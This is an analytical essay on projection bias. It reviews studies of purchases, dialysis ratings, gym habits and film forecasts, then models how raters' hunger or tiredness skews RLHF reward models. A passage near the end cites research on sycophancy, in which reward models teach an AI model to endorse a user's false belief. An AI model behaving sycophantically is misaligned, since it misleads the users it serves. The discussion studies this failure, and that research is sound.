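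Salience is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. In the salience theory of Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, people give too much weight to whichever features of a product stand out when they choose. On a freezing day, a coat's warmth stands out, and its price or cut attracts less attention. A week later, in mild weather, the buyer notices the price and returns the coat. She has weighed the coat's features differently on the two days, without mispredicting her tastes. Salience and projection bias therefore both predict more returns after cold-day orders.

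The two errors affect a reward model similarly, because both bias labels towards whatever the rater's present condition favours. The difference would matter to a developer who wants to correct the labels, because listing every feature of two plans side by side might help a rater who overlooked the price but would do less for one who can't imagine being cold. A company that stores only the plan a user accepted has the equivalent of sales records without return records, so it would struggle to detect either error.

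### Cars, pools and cinema tickets

The largest study concerns cars and houses, which are much harder to return. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, a working paper by Busse, Pope and colleagues (2012), examined more than forty million vehicle transactions and four million house purchases in the United States. According to NBER's summary of the paper, buyers were more likely to choose a convertible when it was warm or sunny, four-wheel drive after a snowstorm, and a black vehicle when it was cold. Sales of black vehicles fell by 5.6% when the weather went from overcast to clear, according to *Weather matters when buying a home or car* (2012), a news account of the work.

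Test drives could explain some of the link between weather and car purchases. A convertible is hard to judge in the rain, and a snowy road is a good place to try four-wheel drive, so shoppers may sensibly wait for suitable weather before visiting the dealer. This explanation works less well for colour, because customers can inspect black paint in any weather and most adults already know that a black car gets hot in the sun.

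Learning about the climate is also an unlikely explanation for most buyers, since long-time residents of a snowy region learn very little about future winters from one snowstorm. It might matter for people who have just moved there. A change in the timing of purchases is harder to dismiss. If a warm weekend persuades someone to buy a convertible in March instead of May, March sales rise even though nobody has made a mistake. To rule this out, researchers have to check whether sales drop by a similar amount in the following weeks.

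A general good mood can't explain why different weather favours different vehicles. If sunshine lifted people's mood, they might be more willing to spend, but that wouldn't make them more willing to buy a convertible and less willing to buy a black car.

The evidence from houses is less persuasive. A swimming pool added about $1,600 more to the price of a house sold in summer than to one sold in winter, and central air conditioning also added more in summer. But a buyer who signs in June may get several weeks of swimming that a January buyer doesn't, and if those weeks are worth $1,600 to a family, the premium isn't a mistake. The sum looks high for part of one summer, particularly as buyers rarely move in on the day they sign, but it isn't absurd. Summer buyers may also differ from winter buyers, for instance if more of them have children at school and want to move during the holidays.

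The final article, *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Busse, Pope and colleagues, 2015), covers only cars and makes a more cautious claim. Projection bias is no longer in the title, and the abstract lists it alongside present bias and salience. Busse and colleagues conclude that the rational explanations they considered can't fully account for the results, and that projection bias and salience are both consistent with them. The forty million transactions allow a very precise estimate of the weather's effect, but they don't help to decide whether projection bias or salience causes it.

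Advance sales of outdoor cinema tickets avoid several of these difficulties. *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor Movie Tickets* (Buchheim and Kolaska, 2017) examines these sales, where a customer's enjoyment depends heavily on the weather on the night of the film but not on the day of purchase. Customers have nothing to test-drive, and a reliable forecast tells them more about the weather on the night of the film than the sky does when they buy. The weather at the time of purchase still strongly influenced advance sales, and the rational explanations that Buchheim and Kolaska examined could not fully account for this.

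Buchheim and Kolaska regard three explanations as consistent with their data. One is projection bias, in which a customer enjoying a warm evening may overestimate how much she will enjoy sitting outside on a cooler one. The others are salience and extrapolative expectations, which here means expecting the present weather to continue in spite of the forecast. A customer who does this may predict her tastes correctly and be wrong only about the weather.

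Mood is a more serious rival explanation here than it was for cars. In *'O Sole Mio*, Bassi, Colacito and Fulghieri gave participants in an experiment choices between safer and riskier options and found that they took more risks when the weather was good. This held for both measured weather and participants' own opinions of it. An advance ticket for an outdoor film is a small gamble on the weather, so a sunny day might sell more tickets by making people more willing to gamble. But mood is itself a state, so if the customer would have turned down the gamble in her usual mood, she could still be projecting a taste for risk rather than for warm evenings.

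### Insurance on polluted days

*Something in the Air* (Chang, Huang and Wang, 2018) used daily variation in air pollution to study health insurance purchases in China. Customers bought 7.2% more contracts on days when pollution was one standard deviation higher (a typical fluctuation). They could cancel at no cost during a cooling-off period, and were 4.0% more likely to do so if pollution in that period was one standard deviation lower than on the day they ordered.

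A single day of bad air hardly changes anyone's need for health insurance over the coming years. Anyone who learned that day that pollution is dangerous would still know it after the air cleared, so the cancellations, like the returned coats, are evidence against learning as the explanation. Chang and colleagues considered several mechanisms and found the most support for projection bias and salience.

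Mood could also explain both the purchases and the cancellations. If good weather makes people take more risks, polluted air may make them more cautious, and cautious people buy insurance and keep it. Inattention could explain the cancellations, but not why people buy more insurance on polluted days. VoxChina's *Air Pollution, Financial Mistakes, and Credit Allocation* discusses evidence from loan repayments that pollution may make people more forgetful. A customer who has decided to cancel may forget to do so on a smoggy day and remember on a clear one, so cancellations would rise in clean air without any change in what she wants.

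The most direct challenge came from a larger study by Jaimie Lien and others, *A reminder in the air*, which CUHK Business School summarises in *Does Air Pollution Prompt People to Purchase Insurance?* The study analysed nearly two million policies from almost 260 Chinese cities between 2012 and 2016. It also found that purchases of supplemental health insurance rose with local pollution, but it found no overall increase for critical-illness insurance, a subcategory. Pollution brought forward purchases that people would have made anyway, and media coverage of its harmful effects best explained the timing. On this account, smog reminds households of a real need for insurance.

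They also surveyed more than 1,000 people and found no sign that residents based their expectations of future pollution on its current level, which Lien takes as evidence against projection bias. But the survey can only detect people who misjudge their future state. A resident could know that next month's air will be cleaner and still overestimate how much she will then care about being insured, and that overestimate is the error the projection formula describes.

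A reminder does not easily explain the cancellations either. If the smog reminded a family to buy a policy it needed, the family should keep the policy when the air improves. But the two studies cover different products and places, so the critical-illness customers may have behaved sensibly while some customers in the earlier study did not.

Other work confirms that attention can increase insurance purchases without any change in air quality. *Risk attention and insurance uptake* examines China during the COVID-19 pandemic, when public funds paid all COVID-related medical expenses and public attention turned to critical illness as the main remaining source of ruinous bills. Contracts for critical-illness insurance increased, but applications that never became contracts increased disproportionately more, particularly among people at lower risk. This matters for the argument from returns because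 it suggests that a surge of attention can also lead to decisions that people don't carry through. The pandemic presumably also made people anxious, so attention wasn't the only thing that changed.

Public information about pollution also affects insurance purchases. In *Public Pollution Information and Private Health Insurance Purchase*, Chen, Yuan and Zhang used the gradual introduction of real-time pollution monitoring across China and measured pollution by satellite. Once the authorities published the readings, higher pollution made households significantly more likely to buy private health insurance. People had been breathing the same air before publication, so discomfort alone can't account for the change. Households learning for the first time how polluted their city is have good reason to reconsider their insurance, but they should learn much less from day-to-day swings once the readings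 are public.

Together, the insurance studies show that air quality on a given day affects what people buy, but they are weaker evidence of projection than the coat data. Any α calculated from such sales would also include the effects of salience, mood and reminders.

### What a sales record leaves out

The weather affected even car sales, so high stakes don't eliminate its influence. The stakes in the laboratory were mostly small, and people might take more care over a car. Ignorance is also a less likely explanation here than in the counting experiment, since most people who order a winter coat have lived through many winters and know what cold and mild days feel like.

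These are real purchases, but nobody measured how cold the buyers felt. Conlin and colleagues know the temperature on the day of an order, but the customer may have spent that day in a warm house. If outdoor temperature is only a rough guide to how cold she felt, simply comparing cold and mild days will tend to understate the effect of feeling cold. The laboratory experiments have less of this problem because the researchers controlled the participants' state more directly.

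Sales records also don't show how much people later enjoyed what they bought. Someone may keep a coat she never wears because she missed the return deadline or didn't want to queue at the post office. Returns can be biased too, because a customer who opens the parcel on an unusually mild day may underestimate how much she will want the coat in January and send it back. To check buyers' predictions, researchers would have to ask them in January how much they value the coat and compare their answers with what they expected when they ordered it.

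## Studies that compare people's forecasts with their later ratings

Health researchers have long compared what people expect of an illness with what patients report. Later studies have made the same kind of comparison for gym visits, everyday preferences and films.

### Life on dialysis

In *The utility of different health states as perceived by the general public*, Sackett and Torrance (1978) asked a random sample of the public to value health states from written descriptions. One was long-term dialysis, in which a machine does the work of failed kidneys. Loewenstein and colleagues report that non-patients valued life on dialysis at 0.39 and dialysis patients valued it at 0.56, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health).

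In the projection formula, the experience is living on dialysis and the state is how much the person has adapted to it. Healthy people know that patients adapt, but underestimate how much. The two figures aren't enough to calculate α, because nobody measured how bad dialysis would be for someone who hadn't adapted at all. If that value were 0.2, the forecast of 0.39 would imply an α of 0.17/0.36, or 0.47. If it were 0, α would be 0.30.

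The figures also come from different people. Patients who cope badly may be less likely to survive or to answer surveys, which would raise the patients' average even if the public made no mistake. Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel avoided this problem by asking patients waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life one year later, with and without a transplant, and then following the same patients for that year. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, patients who received a kidney had predicted a higher quality of life than they later reported, and those who did not had predicted a lower one.

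Smith, Jepson and colleagues (2008), in *Mispredicting and misremembering*, also found that recipients' lives improved by less than they had expected. The two teams overlap, so this may not be independent confirmation. Smith and colleagues also found that patients' memories of life before the transplant were unreliable. Patients who misremember what their lives were like before will find it hard to notice that their forecasts were wrong.

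The recipients' forecasts fit projection bias. Life without dialysis looks wonderful to someone who depends on it, and feels normal a year after the operation. But recipients may also have overestimated how healthy they would be, which is an error about facts rather than tastes. The forecasts of those who did not get a kidney are harder to explain. If they were already used to their illness, their present tastes were a good guide to their tastes a year later, and projecting them should not have distorted their forecasts. They may have expected their disappointment to last longer than it did, or their health to decline when it didn't.

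### Whether patients use the scale differently

A patient's 0.56 may not mean the same as a healthy person's 0.56. If she compares herself with other patients on her ward, she might give 0.8 to a life that a healthy person would rate 0.5. The two could then agree completely about what dialysis is like and still give different numbers. Loewenstein and colleagues reply that when Baron and others made the scales more precise, the gap between the two groups grew when it should have shrunk.

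Researchers can also avoid differences in scale use by having people make choices instead of giving ratings. *Sensitivity and perspective in the valuation of health status* used two standard methods of this kind with dialysis patients and students. In the standard gamble, people say what risk of death they would accept for a chance of full health. In the time trade-off, they say how many years of life they would give up to spend the rest in full health. Patients still valued hypothetical health states more highly than students did. Risks and years mean the same to both groups, so differences in scale use can't easily explain this result. But the patients were presumably older than the students and may have felt differently about risking death.

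Patients might also overstate their well-being, for instance to reassure their caregivers. *Ignorance of hedonic adaptation to hemodialysis* reduced this risk by sampling people's moods during daily life. It found that patients had adapted and that healthy people did not anticipate this. However, the healthy participants also understated their own moods, both when estimating and when recalling them, while patients were quite accurate about theirs. Some of healthy people's error about patients may therefore come from a general tendency to underrate moods, just as a general misjudgment of prices may explain part of the mug results.

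In contrast to the other findings, *Health Valuation of Dialysis with the EQ-5D* (2017), a conference abstract, reports that the public generally valued the health of dialysis patients more highly than the patients themselves did. The EQ-5D is a questionnaire about five aspects of health, such as mobility and pain, and researchers convert the answers to a score using valuations from the general population. The public therefore judges a list of problems without considering dialysis itself. A patient who reports no problems on the list gets a perfect score, even if treatment takes up much of her week, so her own rating can only be equal or lower. The gap was especially large among these patients. Sackett and Torrance had already found that the label attached to a disorder changes how people value it, so the direction of the public's error may depend on whether the question mentions dialysis.

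### Forecasts of feelings

Healthy people asked about dialysis think only about the treatment, while patients asked about their lives also think about their children and work. A similar mismatch underlies a dispute over whether people overestimate their emotional reactions, as research on impact bias suggests they do.

In many studies of impact bias, participants predict how happy they will be if, for example, their candidate wins an election, and afterwards report how happy they are in general. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues argued that many participants take the first question to be about their feelings towards the election. They may predict those feelings correctly and still appear to have exaggerated, because the second question is about their general happiness. When Levine and colleagues asked about both kinds of feeling, for an election and for an exam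 grade, people accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about the event and overestimated only how they would feel in general.

Wilson and Gilbert, who had done much of the original research, replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013). They disputed both the new experiments and Levine and colleagues' reading of earlier studies, and maintained that people do overestimate. The dispute is hard to settle partly because neither wording of the later question is neutral. Mentioning the election reminds people of it and may strengthen the feeling being measured, while a question that leaves it out may not match what people had predicted. A developer who asks users now whether an exercise plan will make them happier, and a month later whether they are happy, would face the same problem.

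For dialysis, at least, thinking only about the illness is probably not the main reason healthy people give low ratings. If it were, reminding them of the rest of life should raise their ratings. Loewenstein and colleagues report that Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson tried a wide range of such reminders, and that ratings fell instead. The only approach that brought their ratings closer to those of patients was getting them to think about adaptation, and it worked only sometimes.

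### Gym habits

People who take up exercise may come to enjoy it more than they expected. Acland and Levy (2015), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, tried to create a gym habit and test whether people foresaw it. They recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not go to a gym regularly. Everyone could earn $25 for one visit in the first week, and half could then earn another $100 by going twice a week for four weeks. Before and after those four weeks, participants predicted how often they would go in five later weeks.

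Acland and Levy reported that in the two months after the payments stopped, the paid group made 0.188 more gym visits a week than it would have without them, judging by the change in the other group. Both groups lowered their forecasts during the paid month, but the paid group lowered its forecasts for weeks without further rewards by 0.421 visits less than the other group did, as if its members had discovered an unexpected liking for the gym. In an earlier version of the paper, Acland and Levy valued the new habit at $2.60 a visit and the habit people had predicted at $0.16, which corresponds to an α of 0.94.

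In *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”*, März (2019) showed that Acland and Levy had reported their estimates incorrectly and that the correct estimates do not confirm that a habit formed. März concludes that people who predicted no habit were right. If so, the α of 0.94 has no meaning, because tastes may not have changed at all. The experiment could also have missed a small habit, because its final sample had only 111 people. An earlier experiment by Charness and Gneezy, with nearly the same payment, measured an increase of 0.64 visits a week.

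Participants made a much larger error about their attendance in general. Before the paid month, they predicted 2.5 to 5.5 times as many visits as they later made. Acland and Levy attribute this mainly to present bias that people fail to foresee. Forecasts also fell by about three quarters of a visit a week over the month. Acland and Levy mention one possible explanation, that people felt keen at the start of the semester and assumed they would stay keen. That would be projection bias, but the data would look the same if people had been too optimistic about their free time.

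Social media may provide a better example of an unforeseen habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave people temporary incentives to use it less and found that the effects persisted, which suggests that it is habit-forming. They also found signs that people pay little attention to habit formation. Someone who ignores it doesn't expect using social media now to make her want it more next month. Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems, which are distinct from failing to foresee a habit.

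### A panel made up mostly of annotators

Few of these studies involved people who label data for a living. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people, 139 of whom (about 87%) gave their occupation as data annotation or AI training. They collected the data to set up a test of whether AI models detect changes in a user's preferences, but the data are also one of the most detailed records of how people forecast their own preferences.

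Participants completed seven surveys over 13 weeks. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences, such as those for spicy food, crowded places and competition, on a seven-point scale and predicted their ratings in every remaining survey. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and chose six of their preferences that it might affect. They rated those six before the event, predicted their later ratings, and rated them again two weeks later. The public dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

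Li and colleagues analysed 470 events that took place or were under way and had complete ratings. After 17.5% of them, two to five of the six linked preferences had moved by at least three points. This share depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 45.7% at two points and falling to 6.6% at four.

These shares don't measure the effect of the events alone. People seldom rate the same thing identically twice, so some ratings would have changed anyway. Participants had also picked the preferences they thought most likely to change. Li and colleagues excluded delayed and cancelled events from the main calculation. Comparing those with the events that went ahead would indicate roughly how much of the change the events caused, although a cancelled holiday may also change a person's preferences.

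Li and colleagues point out that the forecasts allow a direct test of projection bias, which would make people's forecasts change less over time than their actual ratings do. They do not report the result of such a test.

Flat forecasts alone would be weak evidence of projection bias. Suppose a participant's ratings of crowded places go 3, 5, 4, 6 for reasons she can't foresee. Her best forecast is the same number every time, about 4.5, so her forecasts will be flatter than her ratings even if she has no bias. A stronger test would be whether forecasts follow the present rating more closely than later ratings do. If people who rate crowded places at 6 today later rate them at 4.5 on average, but forecast 5.5, their forecasts are two thirds of the way from the later rating to the present one, which would correspond to an α of 0.67.

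Even then, the survey format could explain the pattern. Participants gave the present rating and the forecasts in the same survey, so someone who wanted to appear consistent, or who repeated her last answer, would produce the same result. The forecasts linked to planned events may be more useful, because participants knew that something was about to happen and had named the preferences it might change. The sample is also narrow, with nearly everyone under 40. Li and colleagues released no demographic details for individuals, so readers can't use the public data to compare annotators with the other 21 participants.

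### Forecasts of films

Forecasters did best on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films. From March 2023 to May 2024, its homepage displayed prompts for members to predict how they would rate particular films they hadn't seen. Members ignored 98.8% of these prompts but still made 26,020 forecasts. For 551 of these forecasts, made by 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later, typically after about two months.

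Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, compared these 551 forecasts with the site's own predictions and with three recommenders they trained. The first matches members with films by hidden traits, the second uses the member's ratings of similar films, and the third combines all the available predictions with other data about the film and the member.

| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Pairs of films put in the right order | Average error in stars |
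|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 72% | 0.61 |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 56% | 0.84 |
| Trained, hidden traits | 0.54 | 64% | 0.73 |
| Trained, similar films | 0.56 | 67% | 0.73 |
| Trained, combined | 0.59 | 66% | 0.72 |

The members' forecasts were also almost unbiased. On average, members later rated films 0.02 stars lower than they had forecast, and they gave 3.1 stars to films they had expected to give three. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on MovieLens by Aridor and others that also found such forecasts unbiased on average.

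Members could have remembered their forecasts and repeated them as ratings. Chen and colleagues checked this with 238 films that members had rated at least a month before, and usually years before, but now said they hadn't seen. The forecasts can't have influenced these earlier ratings, yet the two still correlated at 0.67. The recommenders did at least as well on these films, which were mostly popular and had very many ratings.

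For preference labels, the third column of the table matters more than the second. On that measure, the members clearly beat MovieLens, but their lead over the trained recommenders was within sampling error. Members' confidence was not a reliable guide to their forecasts' accuracy. For the same forecast, later ratings fell short by 0.40 stars more when members were most confident than when they were least confident.

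Film ratings are also easy to forecast, because members know a great deal about films and rate only those they choose to watch. They later rated 10.2% of the films they expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they expected to give one. Chen and colleagues adjusted for this selection, and the correlation stayed high, at 0.75 for reasonably well-known films. But members also choose when to watch, and the adjustment can't correct for that. Someone who feels like watching a demanding documentary tonight but is exhausted tomorrow can save it for the weekend. A dialysis patient can't choose her state this way, and neither can a user whose assistant has already ordered tomorrow's dinner.

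### Unbiased on average, wrong on the day

A forecast can be informative and unbiased on average but still be skewed towards how the forecaster feels when making it. Suppose a member would give a documentary 4 stars when rested and 3 when tired, and a light comedy 3.4 stars either way. She doesn't know which evening she will watch, and she is equally likely to be rested or tired, so the documentary's expected rating is 3.5, slightly higher than the comedy's.

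With an α of 0.4, her forecast for the documentary on a day when she is tired is

0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.3,

and on a day when she is rested it is

0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.7.

If the site asks her equally often in each state, her forecasts average 3.5, which is correct. But whenever she is tired she ranks the comedy first, so a preference label collected then would favour the film she will enjoy less on average.

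This bias hardly affects the correlation. As an invented example, suppose the expected ratings of different films have a standard deviation of one star, and the circumstances of each viewing add independent variation of the same size. Perfect forecasts of the expected ratings would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the later ratings, because nobody can foresee those circumstances. If the forecasts were instead 0.2 stars too high on rested days and 0.2 stars too low on tired ones, the correlation would fall only to 0.69. The MovieLens result is therefore compatible with a bias large enough to reverse close comparisons.

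The data offer a rough check on whether a good mood raises a member's forecasts for all films. If it did, comparisons between forecasts made in different weeks should be less reliable than comparisons between forecasts made within a week of each other. Chen and colleagues found almost no difference. Members put 73% of pairs in the right order when they had made both forecasts within seven days, against 72% for all pairs. Moods can change within a week, so this doesn't rule out an effect of mood. The check also can't detect the effect of a state like the tiredness in the example, which makes one film look worse and leaves the other unchanged.

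To detect that kind of bias, the site would have to ask members how tired they were when they made each forecast and calculate the average error separately for tired and rested days. MovieLens didn't record how members felt or when they watched a film. In the example, the documentary's later ratings would be 0.2 stars above the tired forecasts and 0.2 below the rested ones. These errors cancel in the overall average only because the member is tired for half of her forecasts. If the site asked her mostly late in the evening, most of her forecasts would be too low, and so would their average.

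## The mathematics of skewed labels in reward models

A reward model learns from many people in different states, so some of their errors may cancel out, just as errors from tired and rested days can cancel in an average of film forecasts. Putting the projection formula into the Bradley–Terry model shows how much of the error cancels and what remains. This illustrative calculation uses hypothetical utilities and assumes that every rater has an α of 0.4 and that the reward model fits the labels exactly.

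### Hungry and full raters in one pool

The user in the meal-plan example will be hungry tomorrow evening. Let g(s) be the utility of the stew minus the utility of the salad for someone in state s, so that g(hungry) is 2 and g(full) is −1. The formula of Loewenstein and colleagues applies to each dinner separately. Subtracting one prediction from the other gives the gap that a rater in state s′ perceives:

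g̃(s′) = (1 − α) g(hungry) + α g(s′).

She then picks the stew with probability σ(g̃(s′)). Hungry raters perceive a gap of 2 and pick the stew 88.1% of the time. Full raters, as before, perceive a gap of 0.8 and pick it 69.0% of the time. If half the raters are hungry and half are full, the stew wins about 78.5% of all comparisons. The reward model has no record of who was hungry, so it learns the single gap that best explains this share:

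r_stew − r_salad = ln(0.785 / 0.215) ≈ 1.30.

This is better than the 0.8 that full raters alone would produce, but it still misses about a third of the stew's true advantage.

Most of the shortfall comes directly from projection. Write g* for the gap in the state that will apply, and ḡ for the average gap over the states in which people rate. The average perceived gap is then

g* − α (g* − ḡ).

In the example ḡ is 0.5, so projection lowers the average by 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, from 2 to 1.4. If a share q of the raters are full and the rest are hungry, the average perceived gap is the same as if all the raters were full and α were reduced to qα, which here is 0.2.

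The remaining 0.1 arises because the reward model fits the average of the probabilities, not of the gaps. The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so raising a gap from 1.4 to 2 adds 8 percentage points to the chance of choosing the stew, while lowering it to 0.8 subtracts 11. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that a single Bradley–Terry model can't represent a mixture of different Bradley–Terry raters.

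They and others study this mismatch because raters want different things. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's comparisons. It shows that a model trained to please this user can give real users much less utility on average than they could have had, even with unlimited comparisons. But its analysis assumes that each person's choices reflect her true utilities plus random noise, and projection bias violates that assumption. In the meal example, a method that perfectly recovered the average gap behind the labels would learn 1.4, correcting only 0.1 of the 0.7 error.

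### What more labels can't fix

With labels from the mixed pool, the standard error of the fitted gap is about 0.24 for 100 labels and about 0.024 for 10,000. As the number of labels grows, the estimate converges to 1.30 rather than 2.

More data averages out variation between raters. Some people are hungrier than others, some project more, and anyone may click on the wrong dinner by accident. In a large pool, those who favour the stew more than average offset those who favour it less. But more data doesn't correct the average perceived gap, which projection has already shifted towards the gap people feel in their typical state when rating.

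A developer can't detect this from the labels alone, because accurate raters with a true gap of 1.30 would choose the stew just as often. Estimating α therefore requires other information. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) makes the same point about ratings on an absolute scale. If the raters' bias is unknown and its average isn't zero, a developer can't recover the true reward exactly. If the bias is also large enough to reverse the expected ranking, the developer can't identify the best action from the data.

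A mixed pool makes such reversals less likely. When full people dislike a dinner by 1, the ranking flips for true advantages below 0.67 if all the raters are full, but only for those below 0.25 if half are. The stew with a true advantage of 0.5 narrowly lost among full raters but would win in the mixed pool, with a fitted gap of 0.20.

Comparing more than two dinners adds a further complication. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Their examples include the day of the week on which an annotator answers, and a rater's hunger would also qualify. They prove that with hidden context, the reward model ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count, which scores each response by its average chance of beating the alternatives.

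This can favour compromises. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But the medium summary wins just over 50% of its comparisons with either, so it ranks first. The same could happen if the three groups were the same people in three different states.

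The ranking can also depend on which responses the developer chose to compare. In another of their examples, increasing the share of a third response in the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. These examples require strong and opposed preferences. In the meal example, averaging probabilities causes a loss of only 0.1, so projection is the larger problem.

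### When the errors cancel

No error arises, whatever α is, if tastes don't depend on the rater's state or if every rater is already in the state that will apply. Otherwise, errors can still cancel on average even though each rater is wrong. Suppose the user will be moderately hungry tomorrow, with a true gap of 0.5. Very hungry raters with a gap of 2 will overstate the stew's advantage, and full raters with a gap of −1 will understate it by the same amount. If the pool has equal numbers of both, the average perceived gap is 0.5. The errors cancel only because the raters' average taste happens to match the user's taste tomorrow.

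Errors may also cancel across prompts. Suppose half the prompts say the user will be hungry at dinner, and half say she will be full after a late lunch. The table gives the gap the reward model learns for each kind of prompt from different pools of raters.

| | Will be hungry at dinner | Will be full at dinner |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| All raters hungry | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Half hungry, half full | 1.30 | −0.37 |
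| All raters full | 0.80 | −1.00 |

In the mixed pool, the learned gap is 0.70 too low for one kind of dinner and 0.63 too high for the other. These errors nearly cancel, so a developer who checked only the average error, about 0.04, would find almost nothing wrong. But an assistant plans one particular dinner, where the errors don't cancel. The true difference between the two situations is 3, and the reward model learns a difference of 1.67, so it gives tomorrow's hunger only a little over half the weight it should.

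When all the raters share a state, the reward model is accurate for users who will be in that state and least accurate for everyone else. If the raters are all hungry, the model ranks the wrong dinner higher for the full user, since the learned gap of 0.20 favours the stew. A developer who collects all its labels in a single evening shift might therefore do more harm than one whose annotators work at all hours, even if both groups have the same α.

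### When the prompt reveals the user's state

A balanced pool of hungry and full raters doesn't help if the prompt shows which kind of rater gave the label. Suppose users rate the answers to their own questions, and one writes, "I'm stuffed from lunch. What should I cook tomorrow evening?" Labels for prompts like this all come from full people, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.8 for them. It learns a gap of 2 for prompts from users who say they are starving now.

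All these users will be hungry tomorrow evening, so the true gap is 2 in both cases. Their present appetite should not affect the plan, but the reward model has learned that it does. An assistant trained on its scores would lean towards lighter dinners for people who have just eaten. Similarly, if exhausted users ask late at night for a plan for the next morning, an assistant trained on their labels would learn to offer the undemanding plan that appeals to them now, although they will be rested when they carry it out.

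A reward model that fits the labels more accurately makes this problem worse. A model that didn't use the remark about lunch would pool the labels and learn 1.30 for everybody. Using the remark improves the fit but moves the model's estimate for the full user further from the truth. Even if users don't mention their state, a terse message or a reference to the late hour may be enough to indicate it.

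Separate annotators would weaken the connection. An annotator's appetite doesn't depend on whether the prompt mentions lunch, so if half the annotators were hungry and half were full, the learned gap for these prompts would return to 1.30. This assumes that annotators project their own state onto the user. If they instead imagine that the user is full now and extend that fullness to tomorrow, the problem remains.

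Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make a similar conjecture about sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's stated belief even when it is false. They expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because someone with a false belief is likely to favour an answer that agrees with it, and separate labellers would share that belief less often. They also note that this bias need not favour either side of a debate. When users on opposite sides each reward agreement, the reward model learns that agreement is good in general. Projection bias could likewise teach a reward model to match the user's present state, scoring salad higher for full users and stew higher for hungry ones, even if the dataset as a whole favours neither dinner.

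### A general model of shifted labels

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a simpler model that doesn't specify why a rater's state changes her choices. Let p₀ be the chance that raters prefer one response to another under normal conditions. In a fraction f of the labels, the rater's state shifts this chance by δ. The share that the reward model sees is

p̄ = p₀ + fδ,

and the change in the learned reward gap is

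Δr = ln( p̄ / (1 − p̄) ) − ln( p₀ / (1 − p₀) ).

If 20% of labels shift by 15 points, the overall share moves by 3 points. An evenly matched pair goes from 0.50 to 0.53, and its reward gap goes from 0 to about 0.12. In the meal example, the same model has f = 0.5 and δ = −0.19, so the share choosing the stew falls from 0.88 to 0.785 and the reward gap shrinks by 0.70 (Δr = −0.70).

The effect of a given shift in win rate on the reward depends on the starting rate. If a response that normally wins 95% of its comparisons wins only 92%, its reward gap falls by 0.50, about four times the change from the same 3-point drop in an evenly matched pair. It is therefore easy to underestimate shifts in one-sided comparisons by looking only at percentages.

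Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained distress during annotation, for instance from repeated exposure to disturbing material, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate emotional validation. Like the tired annotator who prefers the shorter summary, such a rater needn't be predicting anything.

Distress and projection bias can call for opposite remedies. The developer should want calm annotators if distress distorts the labels, but if projection bias does, the best annotators are those whose state matches the user's when the advice takes effect. A calm annotator may misjudge what a grieving user will want next week, when the user is still grieving. In the distress model, the shift δ depends on the annotator's condition and the subject of the prompt. Under projection bias, it also depends on the user's state when the outcome arrives, and it disappears if the annotator's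 state matches.

Annotators often share a vendor, a schedule and a type of content, so their states may be correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show what this does to the amount of information in the labels with the Kish design effect, a standard correction in survey statistics. If raters come in clusters of n and the correlation within a cluster is ρ, the effective number of independent raters is the actual number divided by

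1 + (n − 1)ρ.

With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters who each give one label provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Correlation doesn't change the average shift fδ, but it makes the shift harder to detect. With 1,000 independent labels on an evenly matched pair, the share has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a shift of 3 points is barely detectable. With the equivalent of 48 independent labels, the standard error is 7.2 points, and the same shift is too small to detect. Correlation also makes a single dataset less predictable. If one vendor's annotators all worked late on the day they labelled it, the fraction of affected labels could be far higher than usual.

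The values of f, δ and ρ in these examples are assumptions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the correlation among RLHF annotators has never been measured directly, and that the true values could be very different.

### When optimisation amplifies the bias

A skewed reward doesn't necessarily lead to worse advice. In the original meal example, the learned gap is 1.30 instead of 2, but both values favour the stew, so an assistant optimised on either would suggest it almost every time. The error matters more when the stew's advantage has to outweigh something else.

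Suppose the stew is also more expensive, and the extra cost reduces its value by 1.6 whether the user is hungry or full. Raters judge the cost correctly, because it doesn't depend on their state. The true gap is now 0.4 in favour of the stew. Hungry raters perceive this gap correctly, but full raters perceive a gap of −0.8. In a half-and-half pool, the stew wins 45.4% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of −0.18. Accurate raters would have chosen the stew 59.9% of the time.

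The ideal policy weights each response by e^(r/λ), where λ is the penalty coefficient β from the training objective. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that a change of Δr in the reward gap therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(Δr/λ). In this example, the error in the labels changes the gap by −0.58, so at a λ of 0.1 it divides the odds of suggesting the stew by about 340.

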